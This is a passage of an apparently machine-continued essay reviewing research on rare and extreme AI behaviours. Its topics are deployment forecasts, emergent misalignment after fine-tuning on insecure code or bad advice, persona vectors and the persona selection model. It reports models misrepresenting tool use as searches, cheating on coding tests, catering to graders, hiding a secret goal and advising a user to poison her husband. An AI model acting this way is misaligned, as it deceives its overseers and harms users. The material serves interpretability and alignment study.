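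OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better than that assumption for most behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

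This approach avoids artificial queries, but it has the same sample-size limit as any other direct count. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Extreme-value forecasts are meant for such cases, but Jones and colleagues checked theirs only on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating billions of queries would have cost too much.

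### Rare for a model and rare among people

None of these studies measures how often people behave in the same way. A behaviour that is rare across queries to a model may be common among people, as criticism was in the advice study by Cheng and colleagues. Conversely, GPT-4 included "microscope" in most of its word lists, although hardly any people did.

We don't know the human rate for most failures. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies. People also invent facts when they answer questions, perhaps more often than that. Without a human figure for the same questions, we can't tell whether fabrication belongs to the tail of human behaviour. Rare failures in heavy use don't show that a model is stranger than people either, because a model that matched human behaviour exactly would also reproduce people's one-in-a-million acts.

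A model and a group of people could show a behaviour at the same overall rate but with a different distribution. If 1% of a model's answers show the behaviour, 1% of queries may produce it every time, or every query may produce it 1% of the time. Among people, a few may do it constantly, or everyone may do it occasionally. Elicitation probabilities, which are measured for each query, separate the two cases for a model. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the trend Jones and colleagues found may mostly reflect differences between queries rather than variation in a model's answers to the same query. To separate the two cases for people, researchers would have to put the same people in the same situations many times.

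The sample-size limit also applies to people. If none of 1,000 participants does something, the human rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times one in a million. Large collections of text could reveal much lower rates, but they do not show how people would answer the queries a model receives.

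## Extreme characters brought out by narrow training

A small amount of further training can make a rare failure common, even on subjects the training did not cover. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one harmful thing starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples do not contain those answers, so much of their content must come from what the model learned earlier.

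### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports. They collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant's reply contains a security flaw that is never pointed out. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on these examples, the team asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. Many answers were ordinary, but in others the model praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, or advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

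The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Other researchers later fine-tuned models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice and got malicious answers 40% of the time.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, co-author Evans (2025) describes a control that kept the insecure code but had users ask for it and give a reason for wanting it. The resulting model showed basically no misalignment. The effect therefore depends on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. An assistant is being helpful when it supplies bad code that a user requested, but not when it slips a flaw into a beginner's program.

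The team also trained a model to comply with harmful requests, to check whether training on insecure code had simply removed the safety training. That model gave almost no malicious answers to the neutral questions. The model trained on insecure code did give malicious answers to them, yet it still refused most harmful requests.

### Why the malice probably came from earlier training

Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write the flawed code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious in general. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious only when writing code, but the data contains no other examples to keep the rest of its behaviour from changing. This explanation works only if the model already connects flawed code with other kinds of malice.

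Reinforcement learning provides further evidence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a number and carries much less information than a written example. Such misalignment was also easy to undo. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no malicious answers.

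Preference training does not seem to be the source of the misalignment. Evans reports that when the team formatted the questions like the coding tasks, base models fine-tuned on the insecure code were even more misaligned than post-trained ones.

These results show that a little narrow training can turn an ordinary assistant into a malicious one. They are weaker evidence that the model already contained a complete malicious character. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still gave acceptable answers most of the time, and Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of misconduct. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

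### Directions that correspond to characters

To see what changes inside a model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in activation space. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added them, one at a time, to the original model's activations. Ten of these features affected misalignment most strongly.

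The most powerful feature, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Monitoring such a feature might reveal a change that a test of ordinary size would miss.

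Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice, and several respond to fiction. Some of what looks like malice may therefore be closer to parody.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a simpler method. For a trait such as "evil", a program writes prompts that elicit it and prompts that elicit its opposite. The team then calculates a persona vector from the two sets of answers, the same way Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated their directions for sycophancy. Adding the evil vector to a model made it write about unethical acts. The vector was also active before an evil answer began, so the team could use it to predict one. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts.

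Researchers can also use the vectors to limit the damage. Subtracting the evil vector after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding it during training, which the developers compare to a vaccine, worked better because the model could fit the bad examples without changing its own weights in that direction.

### The default assistant at the edge of the range

If post-training settles on one character, we can try to locate it among all those a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five descriptions of each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

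The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and analysts. The models' default assistant was almost at the professional end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It was fairly central on each of the next nine directions, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. A model that averaged its characters would have been central on the main direction too.

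"Extreme" here is relative to a list of roles that Claude helped to write, not to a sample of people. The list includes roles that few people resemble, such as leviathan. A list with more roles like accountant would have put the assistant nearer the middle. The method may also have favoured this result, because the analysis included answers in which the model partly played a role while still describing itself as an AI. Including those answers would by itself create a large difference between assistant-like and other answers.

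The direction seems to exist before post-training, since Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions when they fed the post-trained Gemma model's answers to its base version. Post-training keeps the model only loosely tied to its default character. Models stayed close to it on coding and practical questions but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along this direction prevented that.

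### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) combine these findings into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that this refinement happens roughly within the range of existing characters and does not change the Assistant's basic nature.

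On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give the example's reply to its prompt, and training should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. In another, researchers trained a model on repeated statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

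A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning, with the training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with a probability of one in 10,000 that the assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely to write each flawed reply. Each example then doubles the odds of malice, so 14 examples raise its probability from 0.01% to 62%. A very rare character can become the most likely one after a little training if it is more likely than the others to write the training examples.

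But a careless assistant would also write flawed code. If careless and malicious assistants explain the examples equally well, training favours both and does not change their ratio. With four careless assistants for every malicious one, malicious assistants would end up making up 20% of the total.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test on results that are already known. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that most people who write bad code are careless, and counted that result as a success too. With the bird names, a supporter would find it harder to explain both possible outcomes, since few people today use 19th-century names for birds.

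The account implies that post-training makes most characters rare without deleting them, and that a prompt or a small dataset can bring them back. It also implies that extreme behaviours should appear in recognisable combinations. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous conduct to arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from motives no one has written about.

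### How much the characters explain

The three researchers are unsure how complete their account is. The model may be like a neutral simulation engine, with any goals belonging to the characters it plays, or it may have goals of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. There are also possibilities in between. For example, suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads people even though neither character lies, so studying the characters would not reveal the deception.

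An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed on heads and a harmful one if it landed on tails, then had the model continue the message with the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced what the model wrote as the user, or the model as a whole may have acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is right.

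Some mistakes also look unlike those a human character would make. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was true, answered that it was false, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues reply that such errors come from a limited author rather than a strange character. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know better. Similarly, an actor given contradictory stage directions may perform incoherently despite doing their best.

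That is a reasonable reply for any single mistake, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any behaviour that does not fit the theory. They could make it testable by having the same model attempt the same problem while playing several different characters. An error caused by limited ability should appear in all of them, while an error specific to the Assistant character should not.

### Selecting a character or distorting it

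Researchers disagree more deeply about long reinforcement learning. Some expect it to distort the Assistant instead of selecting a better version from the characters in the training text. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks might keep describing itself as honest while its idea of honesty gradually expanded to allow convenient falsehoods. The resulting character would have human-like origins but would no longer resemble anyone in the text.

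Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen as companies increase post-training. They doubt it mainly because reusing an existing character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. But the comparison also supports their critics, because a whale's flipper has the same basic bones as a human arm and looks very different. The researchers add that the theory did not seem to become less useful to them in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they did not measure this.

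The study of sycophancy and graders found that OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed wishes late in training. Training may have distorted the model's behaviour, or it may have selected a familiar character, the student who writes whatever the examiner wants.

Several studies from 2026 test parts of the account. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in a base model's activations as accurately as in those of its post-trained version. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model, but recognising emotion in text is very different from selecting a character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This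 suggests that the outcome depends on what the model had already learned as well as on the new data.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked why some trained habits spread and others do not. They trained 120 models, covering four habits, 15 system prompts and two starting models. One habit was mentioning goblins. It was based on an incident in which OpenAI rewarded a "nerdy" persona for metaphors about creatures, and mentions of goblins spread to other personas. For each model, they subtracted the habit's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means that the habit stayed with the training prompt.

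Habits spread more widely when the training prompt evoked a character close to the default assistant. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrow the habit stayed was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. To test whether this link was causal, the team first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it a habit under that prompt.

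| Habit | Difference without the first step | Difference with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 points | 51.3 points |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 points | −0.1 points |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the default character influences the model's behaviour even when it plays other roles. This supports the idea of a central Assistant, but it fits distortion at least as well as selection. The training probably attached a new habit to the old character, since it is hard to think of an existing character whose defining trait is mentioning goblins. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, penalising changes to a reference character cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

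The spread of a character may also be regular enough to forecast. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five open models and compared how often a character appeared inside and outside the subject of the training. The two rates often fell on a straight line once each was converted to a position on a bell curve. The line was steeper when the researchers changed only the model's early layers, which means an unsafe character spread more readily. Forecasts like this test a theory of characters better than explanations made after the results are known.

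### More extremes in text than in life

Extreme behaviour, such as murder in novels, is far more common in text than in life, so a model that simulates characters learns from a skewed sample. Suppose one employee in 10,000 betrays their employer, and each betrayal produces 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary career, in news reports, court records and thrillers. Betrayals would then fill about 9% of the text about employees, and a model that reproduced this text perfectly would describe betrayal about 900 times as often as it occurs.

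This matters less if the model can tell what kind of text it is continuing. A request for help with a tax return does not resemble the opening of a thriller. But until recently there was little writing about AIs in ordinary life to learn from, and much of the older writing about them is science fiction. Anthropic gives HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of bad role models. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. No human has this goal, so a model can behave in ways far outside the human range while still imitating human writing.

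"The Persona Selection Model" can accommodate such cases because it includes fictional machines among the characters. It proposes adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. It cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of AI behaving badly in the pretraining data made the assistant worse, and more descriptions of AI behaving well made it better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text behind the malicious characters. They identified features that caused misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, and they often came from opinionated blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. The developers have not published these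 models' training text, so the documents are only a plausible sample of it, and the search does not prove that these documents created the features.

The team then tried to produce misalignment from the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on lightly edited human texts, each paired with a matching question, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new user-assistant exchanges that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the texts as inspiration produced 10.4% misaligned answers and fewer than 10% incoherent ones. Exchanges based on random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers.

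The subject of the text therefore mattered, but training on text about villains was not enough to make an assistant act like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model-written examples worked because they tied an existing character to the assistant's role. The format of the examples or the style of machine-written text could also explain the difference, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

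Models can therefore be too mild or too extreme. The default assistant is milder than many people, and SimBench found that it is poor at predicting the questionnaire answers of manipulative people. The characters that narrow training brings out can be more extreme than almost anyone. We cannot say by how much, because none of these studies put the same questions to people, whether or not those people had just been paid to write insecure code.
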